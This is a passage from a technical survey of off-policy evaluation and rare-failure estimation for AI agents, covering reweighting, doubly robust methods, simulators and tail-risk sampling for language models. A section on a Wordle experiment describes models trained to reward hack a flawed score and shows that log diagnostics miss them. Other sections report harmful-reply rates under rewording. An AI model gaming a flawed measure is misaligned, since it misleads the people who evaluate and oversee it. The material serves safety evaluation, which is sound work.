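Xie and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their method is at most proportional to the cube of the horizon when each step can add to the total outcome. If the total has a fixed ceiling, as when an episode counts as harmful at most once, the error is at most proportional to the horizon. Counting harm this way requires the recorded situation to include whether harm has already occurred. Going from five decisions to ten multiplies the first bound by eight and the second by two. Under trajectory weighting, the same change multiplies the office agent's mean squared weight by 165.

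Yin and Wang improve on this method for problems with so few situations and actions that each situation-action pair appears often in the log. They count how often each pair leads to each next situation, which gives a smaller error and doesn't require the logging probabilities. They describe estimators of this type as essentially model-based, since the counts form a small model of the world.

The exponential growth disappears under the Markov property, the assumption that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Suppose a wrong change at step 3 makes a customer send confusing instructions at step 7. If the record of step 7 omits the earlier mistake, the evaluator will mix this customer's requests with ordinary ones and get the wrong answer. The evaluator could avoid this by treating the entire history as the situation, but then hardly any two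 trajectories would share a situation, leaving almost nothing to pool. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can avoid exponential growth in this general case.

The logging policy must also visit every situation that the target policy would, and not too much less often. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) shows how easily this condition fails when the number of possible situations is unlimited. For example, if a new policy attracts more customers to a queue, very long queues become more common by a factor that keeps rising with the length of the queue. Mehrabi and Wager cap the occupancy weights to keep the estimate stable. They raise the cap as data accumulate, so the estimate still converges on the true value, but more slowly than usual if extreme weights are common enough.

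### Reweighting text

Language-model agents are a hard case for all these methods. An agent usually responds to its whole transcript so far, and few transcripts are ever repeated. Its actions are also long. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the token probabilities, so a 300-token reply behaves like 300 decisions. If the mean squared weight were only 1.05 per token, it would be about 2.3 million for the whole reply, and the evaluator would need that many logged replies to get the equivalent of one reply from the untested agent.

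According to *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), nearly all the weights in such cases are close to zero, and an occasional one is enormous. In a small sample, the reweighted records then contribute almost nothing. Many evaluators also can't compute the weights, because they use the models through a commercial interface that doesn't provide the probability of each response.

The office example avoided the problem by sorting replies into two classes, acting and asking, and comparing only the probabilities of the classes. An evaluator can estimate those probabilities by running the new agent and counting its replies in each class. Comparing classes works if all replies in a class have the same consequences in the same situation. Taufiq discusses a more general method that weights by a compact numerical description of the action, but warns that its underlying assumption does not always hold.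 For single decisions, Taufiq proposes weighting each outcome by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. This reduces variance without adding bias when the evaluator knows the ratio, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it.

### Correcting by meaning

OTROPE extends the idea of a compact description to free text. The evaluator has human-rated responses from an older model and a larger set of unrated responses from the new model to prompts of the same kind. Language-model judges rate both sets. Their ratings of the new responses give a first estimate, and comparing their ratings of the old responses with the human ratings shows how far the judges tend to be wrong.

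To apply the correction, the evaluator needs to know which old responses resemble the new ones. A separate program turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance, then weights the old responses so that, together, they match the new ones as closely as possible. In the simplest form, each new response's share of the weight goes to the old response nearest in meaning. The version that Xiang and colleagues ran spreads that share over several nearby responses. The final estimate is the judges' average rating of the new responses plus the weighted average of their errors on the old ones, which makes OTROPE a doubly robust method.

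Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. The quantity to predict was how often people would prefer the target model's response to an opponent's. These are the average errors, in percentage points, when the judges decided by majority vote:

| Method | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) |
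|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust, with likelihood ratios | 13.0 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Judges, corrected without reweighting | 12.4 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| OTROPE | 2.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

With this correction, the small judge models did better than a much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, used alone, which had errors of 15 to 23 points in these three cases. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less secure than the other two because OTROPE's error varied between runs by about as much as its average. The comparison with importance sampling also needs some care, because token probabilities were unavailable and Xiang and colleagues had to estimate the ratios with a classifier. The 41.4 points therefore include the classifier's mistakes as well as the method's inherent variance.

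OTROPE has its own coverage condition, which requires that the new model's responses fall within the range of meanings that the rated responses span, and that the judges' errors change gradually as meaning changes. The assumption about the judges' errors is reasonable for general quality but less so for harm. Two replies that confirm a bank transfer may differ by one digit in the account number and have nearly the same embedding, yet one of them sends the money to a stranger. OTROPE's errors are also too large for rare events, since an estimate that is typically off by three points is of little use for measuring a harm rate of 1%. Xiang and colleagues evaluate only single responses and leave multi-turn conversations for future work.

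### A test with exact weights

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a forum post from 2026, uses a small experiment to show how importance sampling behaves with a language model when the evaluator knows every probability. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden word and gets coloured clues after each one. The experiment trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, to play with a list of 156 words, which was short enough to calculate the exact probability of each guess. The logging policy played 2,000 games and guessed at random 15% of the time, so that every word had some chance of appearing.

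The author wanted to know whether the log would reveal reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a flawed measure while getting worse at the real task. The flawed measure gave extra credit for letters in the wrong position, and the true one rewarded solving the word quickly. The author tried seven times to produce a hacking model through reinforcement learning, without success. The author then trained models to imitate a scripted player that exploited the flaw, and counted a model as a hacker if its flawed score rose while its true score fell. The subtlest hacker solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the model it started from, but took longer over them.

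For each model, the author compared the self-normalised trajectory-level estimate of the flawed score with the score the model got when it actually played:

| Model | Effective sample size, as a share of 2,000 games | Estimate from the log | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant of the logging policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed score, but not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
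| Degraded model | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Best harmless improver | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The author had decided in advance to trust an estimate only if its effective sample size was at least 5% of the log's size. The three estimates that passed were accurate to within about 0.015. Of the four that failed, two were almost exactly right and one was off by 0.122. An evaluator could not have told which of those four were accurate without playing the games.

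A low effective sample size is a sign that a model has moved away from the logging policy, whether for better or worse, and does not by itself reveal hacking. Effective sample size collapsed for every certified hacker that the author evaluated this way. But the best harmless improver also fell below the threshold, at 0.03, even though it was much better at the real task than the logging policy, while the degraded model did not. The author also adjusted a harmless model until its weights varied about as much as those of the hacker that solved more games, and compared the two on six diagnostics. None of the diagnostics met the author's preset test for tracking hacking more closely than distance from the logging policy.

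Better coverage would not have solved the whole problem, because the table's estimates are of the flawed score. All the hackers actually scored higher on it than the logging policy, so a perfect estimate would have made them look like improvements. The evaluator would still have needed a log of true scores to find out that they were not.

The experiment also revealed an easy mistake in applying the per-decision method. When the author normalised the weights separately at each turn, using only the games still in progress, the estimate for the harmless variant rose to between 0.484 and 0.513, well above its actual score, because finished games dropped out of the calculation. The same mistake would be easy to make with office tasks of different lengths. Keeping finished episodes in the denominator with an outcome of zero avoids it.

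One other measure, the share of a model's guesses that the logging policy would make almost only through random exploration, did separate the models. It was at most 0.05 for the harmless models, 0.12 for the degraded one and 0.15 or 0.16 for the certified hackers. The author regards it as a candidate signal, not a detector, because a model could hack using words that the logging policy already favours. The study used only one random seed for these estimates, one tiny model and one flawed measure, and its games lasted at most six turns. A company replacing its office agent could similarly count how often the new agent does things the old one almost never did, which would at least help it choose the requests on which to test the new agent directly.

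## Sampling failures on purpose and correcting for it

An evaluator who can run the new agent can pick a mix of test cases in which failures are common. The raw failure count from such a test is far too high, but importance weights correct it. Statisticians use the term "proposal" for the distribution that the evaluator samples from.

### How much the method can save

Suppose the office agent closes the wrong account once in a million requests. If we estimate that rate by simply counting failures, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million requests.

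Now suppose the evaluator finds a proposal under which the same failure happens in 1% of runs. Then 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each is 10,000 times as likely under the proposal as in use, so each has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million, again with an error of about 10%.

This is the ideal case, in which the proposal makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that covers the other cases too:

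(relative error)² = (1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *N* is the number of runs and *r* is the share of them that fail. *D* is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. It measures how uneven the weights are, and is zero when they are all equal. If a tenth of the proposal's failures represent nearly all the failures that happen in use, *D* is about 9, and the evaluator needs about 100,000 runs instead of 10,000.

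A good proposal must therefore make failures common while keeping the relative frequencies of different failures about right. The second is harder because the evaluator doesn't know in advance how failures happen in use.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Evaluators can find failures by training a program to predict them, but a good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. They recorded each starting position, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed, then trained a program on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting position.

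To find a failure, the evaluator draws many starting positions, runs the finished agent from the one the predictor rates riskiest, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator draws starting positions at random, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, runs the agent from those kept, and weights the outcomes to correct for the selection. The square root is the best choice because the same start can end differently from run to run. A start that fails 4% of the time gets twice as many tests as an equally common one that fails 1% of the time. Only the relative risks have to be right, so if the predictor rates every start ten times too risky, as one trained on a weaker agent might, the factor cancels.

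Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The search figures are medians over five agents:

| Episodes needed | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
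| To estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. For the humanoid, the reduction in episodes is about 3,000-fold for finding a failure but 34-fold for estimating the rate. The reduction is smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate must include all kinds of failure in roughly the right proportions.

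The predictor also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed during random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. They saw a mild case when they simply reran the starting positions that had caused failures in training. This found no failures for one humanoid agent, because it had learned to handle those positions but could still fail from others. An office agent could break the assumption more seriously. Its early versions might close the wrong accounts because they misread names, while the finished version might read names perfectly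 but close accounts to clear a backlog.

### Rare inputs to a language model

A language model's failure may be rare because few users send the input that triggers it, or because an ordinary input triggers it only once in a million replies.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2025) studied only the first case. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the model in that work always outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so only the inputs are random. The task is to estimate how often random inputs from a given source make the model output a particular token. Wu and Hilton ran small models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources to establish the true rates.

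Some of the methods search for inputs that trigger the token and reweight them. For the rarest tokens, these methods often find no such inputs and estimate the probability as zero. Another method uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. It splits the activations from each of *n* ordinary inputs into two parts and recombines the parts into *n*² artificial cases. This avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the two parts as independent and in practice overestimates the probability of the rarest events.

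Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten events. At each stage, the evaluator keeps the samples closest to the failure, then copies and varies them for the next stage. The evaluator then multiplies the proportions kept at the six stages to estimate the event's probability. Their version also works on activations and relies on a fitted description of which activations are normal. If that description is wrong about extreme cases, the method can badly underestimate the probability.

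On three small models, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, the staged method did best on two models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that overestimates did best. The Itakura–Saito loss, an established score that penalizes underestimates more, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid the infinities, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real failure wouldn't know. The score that Parulekar and Liu recommend stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

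The average squared relative error has the opposite fault. Yang and colleagues point out that it assigns an error of 81 to an estimate ten times too high but never more than 1 to an underestimate. A method that always estimated a probability of zero could therefore beat one that was usually close but occasionally far too high. Anyone choosing a method for a safety certificate should decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before looking at the rankings.

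### Rare outputs from an ordinary input

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how often a model's randomness leads to a harmful reply when the input is fixed. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

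Sampling 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweighted the harmful replies to reflect how likely the original was to produce them. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, their method partly blends the copy with the original and can let the original finish a reply that the copy started. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 replies by the original model, with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

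That comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 replies was harmful. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and 10,000 replies are far too few to confirm a rate that low. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies.

Their results also show how much the exact wording matters. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in seven million with the original wording and one in 700 with the worst of the 25. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

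To predict failures across a whole deployment, the evaluator needs to know how the probability of failure varies from request to request. If 1% of requests carry a risk above some limit, a batch of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) makes such forecasts using extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the largest values in a much bigger one. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team found that measuring each request's risk directly would take too many samples, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in.

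Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their own estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the remaining 70% had very similar requests in the 30%. The test shows that the method can predict risks for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for requests on new subjects.

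### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of rarer events by training the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, adjusts a copy of the model step by step until the event becomes common. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven.

Training needs a signal that improves before the event has ever happened, since a yes-or-no label would be "no" almost every time. One suggestion is to use something that every failure requires. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the deletion command alone. Including some harmless cases only wastes samples. Leaving out some of the failures is worse, because the penalty can't bring them back.

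The tests of the method covered more than 300 events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. The estimates for these events can be checked independently, although the events aren't safety failures. The evaluator can add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the word at each step, so every sample contributes to the reference figure even if the word never appears. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion samples to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10%.

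For words with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such rare words were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 plain samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. Real failures seldom provide such a direct training signal, so the efficiency gain may be smaller for them.

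*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a proposal. The original model writes many replies in parallel, and the method pauses them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if a group's two unfinished replies have a weight of 0.01 each and are copied to make ten, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.002. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but well-chosen groups make it more precise.

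On a task where a small model occasionally writes a toxic children's story, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues report that its average estimate was within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, compared with 10% and 35% for two methods that use proposals. Those differences mean little because the reference rate, 12.4 per million, is itself uncertain by about 28%, since it is based on only 13 toxic replies in about a million. The spread between repeated runs is better evidence, and it was about half as large for the best version as for the other two methods, whose estimates varied more than those from plain sampling would have with the same number of samples.

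### Proposals that miss failure modes

Any method that uses a proposal can miss some of a system's failure modes, or distinct ways of failing. A complex system usually has several. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), which concerns the testing of safety-critical machines, describes them as separate regions, each with its own most likely scenario. A proposal that samples from one region may never sample from another.

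Suppose the office agent's wrong closures have two causes, customers who share a name and customers who forward someone else's email, and each causes 0.5 failures per million requests. The evaluator's proposal is full of shared names but contains no forwarded emails. The agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, giving 100 failures with a weight of 0.00005 each. The estimate is 0.5 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.6, but the true rate is 1.0. A million runs would narrow the interval to about 0.49 to 0.51.

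The result is hardly better if the proposal produces the second kind of failure only once in a million runs. In 99% of tests with 10,000 runs, none of these failures occur and the estimate is about 0.5 per million. In the other 1%, one occurs, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about 50 per million. The average over many tests is exactly 1.0 per million, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost every evaluator who uses it will report about half the true rate.

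Several routine checks would miss the problem:

- The effective sample size of the failures is 100 out of 100, because their weights are all equal. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can stay high however badly the proposal covers failures it has not yet produced.
- Repeating the test with the same proposal gives the same answer.
- The average weight falls short of 1 by the share of requests that the proposal leaves out, but if forwarded emails make up 0.1% of requests, it is 0.999, and chance variation in the weights would normally hide the difference.

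*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) likewise finds that general-purpose methods can dangerously underestimate failure rates without any diagnostic revealing the error.

Mixing in some ordinary requests closes the gap in coverage in theory, but seldom finds the missing failures. If a tenth of the 10,000 runs use ordinary requests, the chance of seeing a failure from a forwarded email is about one in 2,000. A 95% chance of seeing one would take about six million ordinary requests. Uesato and colleagues could be confident that their predictor covered the humanoid's failures because they had also run the humanoid for 20 million ordinary episodes. They suggest running plain tests alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal a failure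 mode too rare for the plain tests to find.

Building a second proposal in a different way takes less work. It would reveal the gap if it included forwarded emails, though two proposals built from the same known failures may well miss the same failures. The evaluator can also take failures from actual use and calculate how likely the proposal was to produce each one. If it was very unlikely to produce a real failure, the estimate is too low to rely on. Without such evidence, the evaluator should describe the result as the rate of the failures that the proposal can find.

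The problem also appears when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues built two proposals for sampling stories above one toxicity score, then reused the samples to estimate the rate for a lower score. Lowering the score raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million, but the reused samples gave estimates of only 113 and 121, about 60% too low. Their own method, which samples from the original model, gave estimates between 285 and 330. A company that broadens its definition of harm after an incident would therefore have to rebuild its proposal before updating the certificate.

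In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure how common poor coverage is. They collected a billion short replies from a small model and labelled them for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This gave them real examples for 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They checked each proposal against 250 of these examples per combination. An evaluator can measure how realistic a proposal's failures are from those failures alone, but measuring coverage requires real failures from the original model.

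No method produced an accurate proposal from few model runs. On one swearing task, a proposal that took 19,000 runs to build gave the real examples probabilities about 80 billion times too low, on a geometric average. A proposal trained on real examples reduced that factor to about 22 but took 3.7 million runs. The behaviour occurs about 56 times per million replies, so counting how often it appeared in about 1.8 million runs would have estimated its rate to within 10%.

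## Predicting with a learned model or a simulator

Instead of reweighting the old agent's records, an evaluator can use them to learn what each action leads to, then work out what would follow from the new agent's actions. The simplest version, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, fits a function *ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the probability of harm after action *a* in situation *s*. The estimate is then

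average over logged situations *s* of [sum over actions *a* of *π*(*a* | *s*) × *ĥ*(*s*, *a*)]

In the office log, the fitted function is the two recorded harm rates, 2% and 0.1%, so the estimate is again 1.05%. The method doesn't require knowing the old agent's probabilities, so it also works on records of human staff.

A fitted function gives a prediction even for actions that nobody has tried. Suppose the old agent changed addresses both with and without asking for confirmation, but always asked before closing an account. The log shows harm rates of 0.1% for confirmed address changes, 2% for unconfirmed address changes and 0.3% for confirmed closures. If the evaluator assumes that not asking adds the same number of percentage points to the risk of every kind of request, the predicted harm rate for unconfirmed closures is 2.2%. If the evaluator assumes instead that not asking multiplies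 the risk by the same factor, the prediction is 6%. Both assumptions fit the log perfectly. The direct method thus replaces coverage with an assumption about the form of the function, and the log can't test that assumption for untried actions, where the prediction depends on it most.

### Fitted Q evaluation

When a task has several decisions, an early action can cause harm later by changing the situation. The value function, usually written *Q*(*s*, *a*), allows for this. Here it is the expected number of harms from now on if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and the target policy makes all later decisions. It equals the harm expected at this step plus the value expected in the next situation. Fitted Q evaluation uses this relationship to build up the function one step at a time:

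1. Fit a first function, *Q*₁, to the immediate outcome of each logged step.
2. For each logged step, take the situation that came next and average *Q*₁ over the actions the target policy would take there. Add this to the recorded outcome.
3. Fit *Q*₂ to these totals. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the function looks ahead to the end of the episode.
4. Average the last function over the starting situations and the target policy's first actions.

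For example, suppose each office task consists of two account changes. An unasked first change leaves the account muddled in 10% of cases, and a muddled account makes the second change five times as risky. The first fit gives these harm rates for the second change:

| Account | Without asking | After asking | Average for the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Muddled | 10% | 0.5% | 5.25% |

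The second fit adds the expected later harm to the harm from the first change itself. If the agent makes the first change without asking, the total is 2% + 0.9 × 1.05% + 0.1 × 5.25% = 3.47%. If it confirms the change first, the total is 0.1% + 1.05% = 1.15%. The new agent takes each action half the time, so it would cause an average of 2.31 harms per 100 tasks.

The method needs records of each situation and action, but it doesn't need a logged task that matches the new agent's choices from beginning to end. In 100,000 of the old agent's tasks, about 1,000 second changes involve a muddled account, and the agent makes only about 100 of those without asking. The 10% in the table would therefore be based on about ten harms.

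If there are too many situations to tabulate, the evaluator fits a formula or a neural network, and the repeated fitting can go badly wrong. Jiang and Xie describe a result from 1996 that the estimates can diverge even with unlimited data and a family of functions that contains the true value function. (This last condition is called realizability.)

Suppose situation A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode instead. No harm ever occurs, so the true value of both situations is zero. The evaluator fits a function with one adjustable number, *w*, which assigns *w* to A and 2*w* to B. The function is correct when *w* is zero. But with equal numbers of records from A and B, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies *w* by 1.188. Any starting guess other than zero is therefore about 31 times as large after 20 rounds.

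This happens because each round fits a new target, and the family must contain a good fit for every target, not just for the final answer. The formal condition, Bellman completeness, is that updating any function in the family gives another function in the family. In this example, letting A and B have separate values satisfies it. But Jiang and Xie point out that a richer family can violate the condition more than a smaller one, so using a bigger neural network may not fix the problem.

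Jiang and Xie also show that the error in the final estimate is the sum of the one-step errors, averaged over the situations and actions that the *target* policy visits. Fitting keeps those errors small only where the *logging* policy went. If the target policy visits each situation-action pair at most *C* times as often as the logging policy did, the final error is at most the number of decisions times √*C* times the typical one-step error on the log. With 20 decisions, *C* = 25 and a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, the estimate could be off by as much as 10 points.

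Stronger assumptions about the value function can reduce the coverage needed. If the value function is a weighted sum of known features, such as the amount of money involved and the age of the account, the log has to cover the combinations of features that matter to the target policy, but not every situation. The evaluator then relies on the features to generalize from one situation to another. Even good features with good coverage don't always suffice, as a theorem in the next section shows.

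### Running the agent inside a learned environment

A third approach is to learn a simulator of the environment. The evaluator uses the log to fit a model that predicts the next situation and the outcome from the current situation and the agent's action. The new agent then acts inside this simulator, which produces a new situation after each action until the episode ends. The estimate is the average outcome over many such episodes. This approach replaces the coverage assumption with the assumption that the model stays accurate in whatever situations the new agent reaches.

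It is hard to choose a good simulator without already knowing what it should predict. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, note that methods for evaluating policies have their own settings, such as the neural network's design, and that it is unclear how to tune them. The natural measure, which compares each simulator's next situation with the one in the log, is biased when the environment is random.

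The office agent shows how serious the bias can be. Harm follows 2% of its unasked changes. A simulator that produces harm at random in exactly 2% of cases will differ from the log in about 3.9% of cases, because its harms rarely coincide with the recorded ones. A simulator that never produces harm will differ in only 2%, so picking the simulator with the fewest differences would mean choosing the one that predicts no harm. Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead test how well each simulator's implied value function satisfies the relationship between one step and the next.

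Even a simulator that is nearly right at each step can be badly wrong over a long episode. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that it takes a wrong turn, after which the rest of the episode no longer resembles what would really have happened:

| Steps in the episode | Episodes that go wrong by the end | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.2 |

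Making the episode ten times as long multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 70, because the simulation has more chances to go wrong and stays wrong for longer. Running more simulated episodes doesn't help, because they all come from the same faulty simulator. Errors can build up less in real environments, for example if a customer notices a mistake and steers the conversation back.

Guarantees based on an agent's error rate per step also weaken as tasks get longer. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks that either succeed or fail. If an agent makes its first fatal mistake at an average rate of *ε* per step, and bad luck makes a recoverable situation unrecoverable with a probability of at most *c* per step, then its success rate over *T* steps is at least 1 − *T*(*ε* + *c*). With *ε* = 0.5% and *c* = 0.1%, this guarantees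 a success rate of at least 70% over 50 steps, but over 200 steps the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. To estimate *ε* from old data, Irpan and colleagues assume that the error rate in logged situations approximates the rate in situations the new policy would reach, which they admit is a strong assumption.

The agent's own choices can also lead it into the situations that the simulator predicts worst. If the old agent never made unrequested changes to joint accounts, the simulator's training data has no examples of the complaints these cause, and the simulator may treat them like any other change. A new agent that often makes such changes will spend much of its time in situations the data doesn't cover, even if it doesn't know about the simulator's weakness.

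Choosing among agents makes the problem worse. Suppose a company compares 20 candidates that all have a true harm rate of 1%, and the simulator's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The candidate with the lowest predicted harm rate will have a prediction of about 0.44% on average, because the company has selected the one whose harm rate the simulator underestimated most.

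### Correcting a model with the records

In the doubly robust estimator for a single decision, each logged record *i*, with situation *s*, action *a* and outcome *y*, contributes

*ĥ*(*s*, *π*) + *w* × [*y* − *ĥ*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *ĥ*(*s*, *π*) is the model's prediction averaged over the actions the new agent would take, *w* is the importance weight, and the bracketed term is the model's error on the recorded action. The estimate is the average contribution over all records.

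To see why this works, suppose first that the model is right. Its errors then average zero for every situation and action, so the second term averages zero whatever the weights are, leaving the correct prediction. Now suppose that the weights are right but the model may be wrong. The same contribution can be rearranged as

*w* × *y* + [*ĥ*(*s*, *π*) − *w* × *ĥ*(*s*, *a*)]

The first term is the ordinary reweighted estimate, which is correct on average if the weights are correct. The bracket then averages zero, because reweighting the model's predictions for the old agent's actions gives the model's average prediction for the new agent's actions. The full estimate is also correct on average if the model is correct, even if the weights are wrong.

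In the office case, an evaluator might have the wrong harm rate for unasked changes, perhaps because the model was built from another company's data. The evaluator might also be wrong about how often the old agent acted without asking, which would distort the weights. This table shows the estimate each method would give with a very large log. The true harm rate for unasked changes is 2%, the old agent acted without asking 10% of the time, and the correct answer is 1.05%.

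| Model's harm rate for unasked changes | Assumed share of unasked changes in the log | Model alone | Reweighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (right) | 10% (right) | 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 10% (right) | 0.55% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 2% (right) | 20% | 1.05% | 0.56% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.55% | 0.56% | 0.80% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.55% | 5.05% | −4.95% |

In the second row, the model predicts 0.55%. Unasked changes make up 10% of the log, have a weight of 5 and cause harm one percentage point more often than the model predicts. The correction is therefore 0.10 × 5 × 1% = 0.5%, which brings the total to 1.05%.

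When the model and the weights are both wrong, the error is the product of the two mistakes, averaged over the log. If both mistakes are small, their product is even smaller, which is the method's main practical advantage. In the fourth row, the combined estimate is closer to the truth than either method alone. In the last row, the model's prediction is too high and the weight is five times too large, so the combined estimate is a negative harm rate, which is worse than either method alone.

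Double robustness also can't make up for missing records. If the old agent had always asked before making a change, there would be no records to correct the model's prediction for changes made without asking, so the estimate would be only as good as that prediction.

In 2016, Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended the estimator to tasks with several decisions. It starts with the value function's prediction for the first situation. At each later step, it compares the function's prediction with the recorded outcome plus the predicted value of the next situation, and multiplies the difference by the product of the weights so far. A good value function keeps these differences small, so large weights add less error. But the weights still grow exponentially with the horizon, and Jiang and Xie note that the estimator needs about as much data as other forms of importance sampling.

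### A diffusion simulator for language-model agents

For language-model agents, the environment is typically a website, a set of files or a customer, and a simulator has to produce what the agent would read next. Another language model can write this text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that simulates seven kinds of environment this way, including terminals, web pages and Android phones, and OpenAI has built a similar simulator for the responses of software tools.

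Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply the idea directly to off-policy evaluation. Their concern is that a simulator writing one token at a time can make an early mistake that corrupts the rest of the page. They therefore use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up over many rounds, producing the whole observation at once. Their system, ADWM, works like this:

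1. An encoder turns each observation in the log into a list of 64 numbers.
2. An adapter converts the list for the current observation into a form the new agent can read, and the agent chooses an action.
3. The diffusion model generates the list for the next observation in 50 rounds of cleaning.
4. Two small networks predict the score and whether the episode has ended. If it hasn't, the process returns to step 2.

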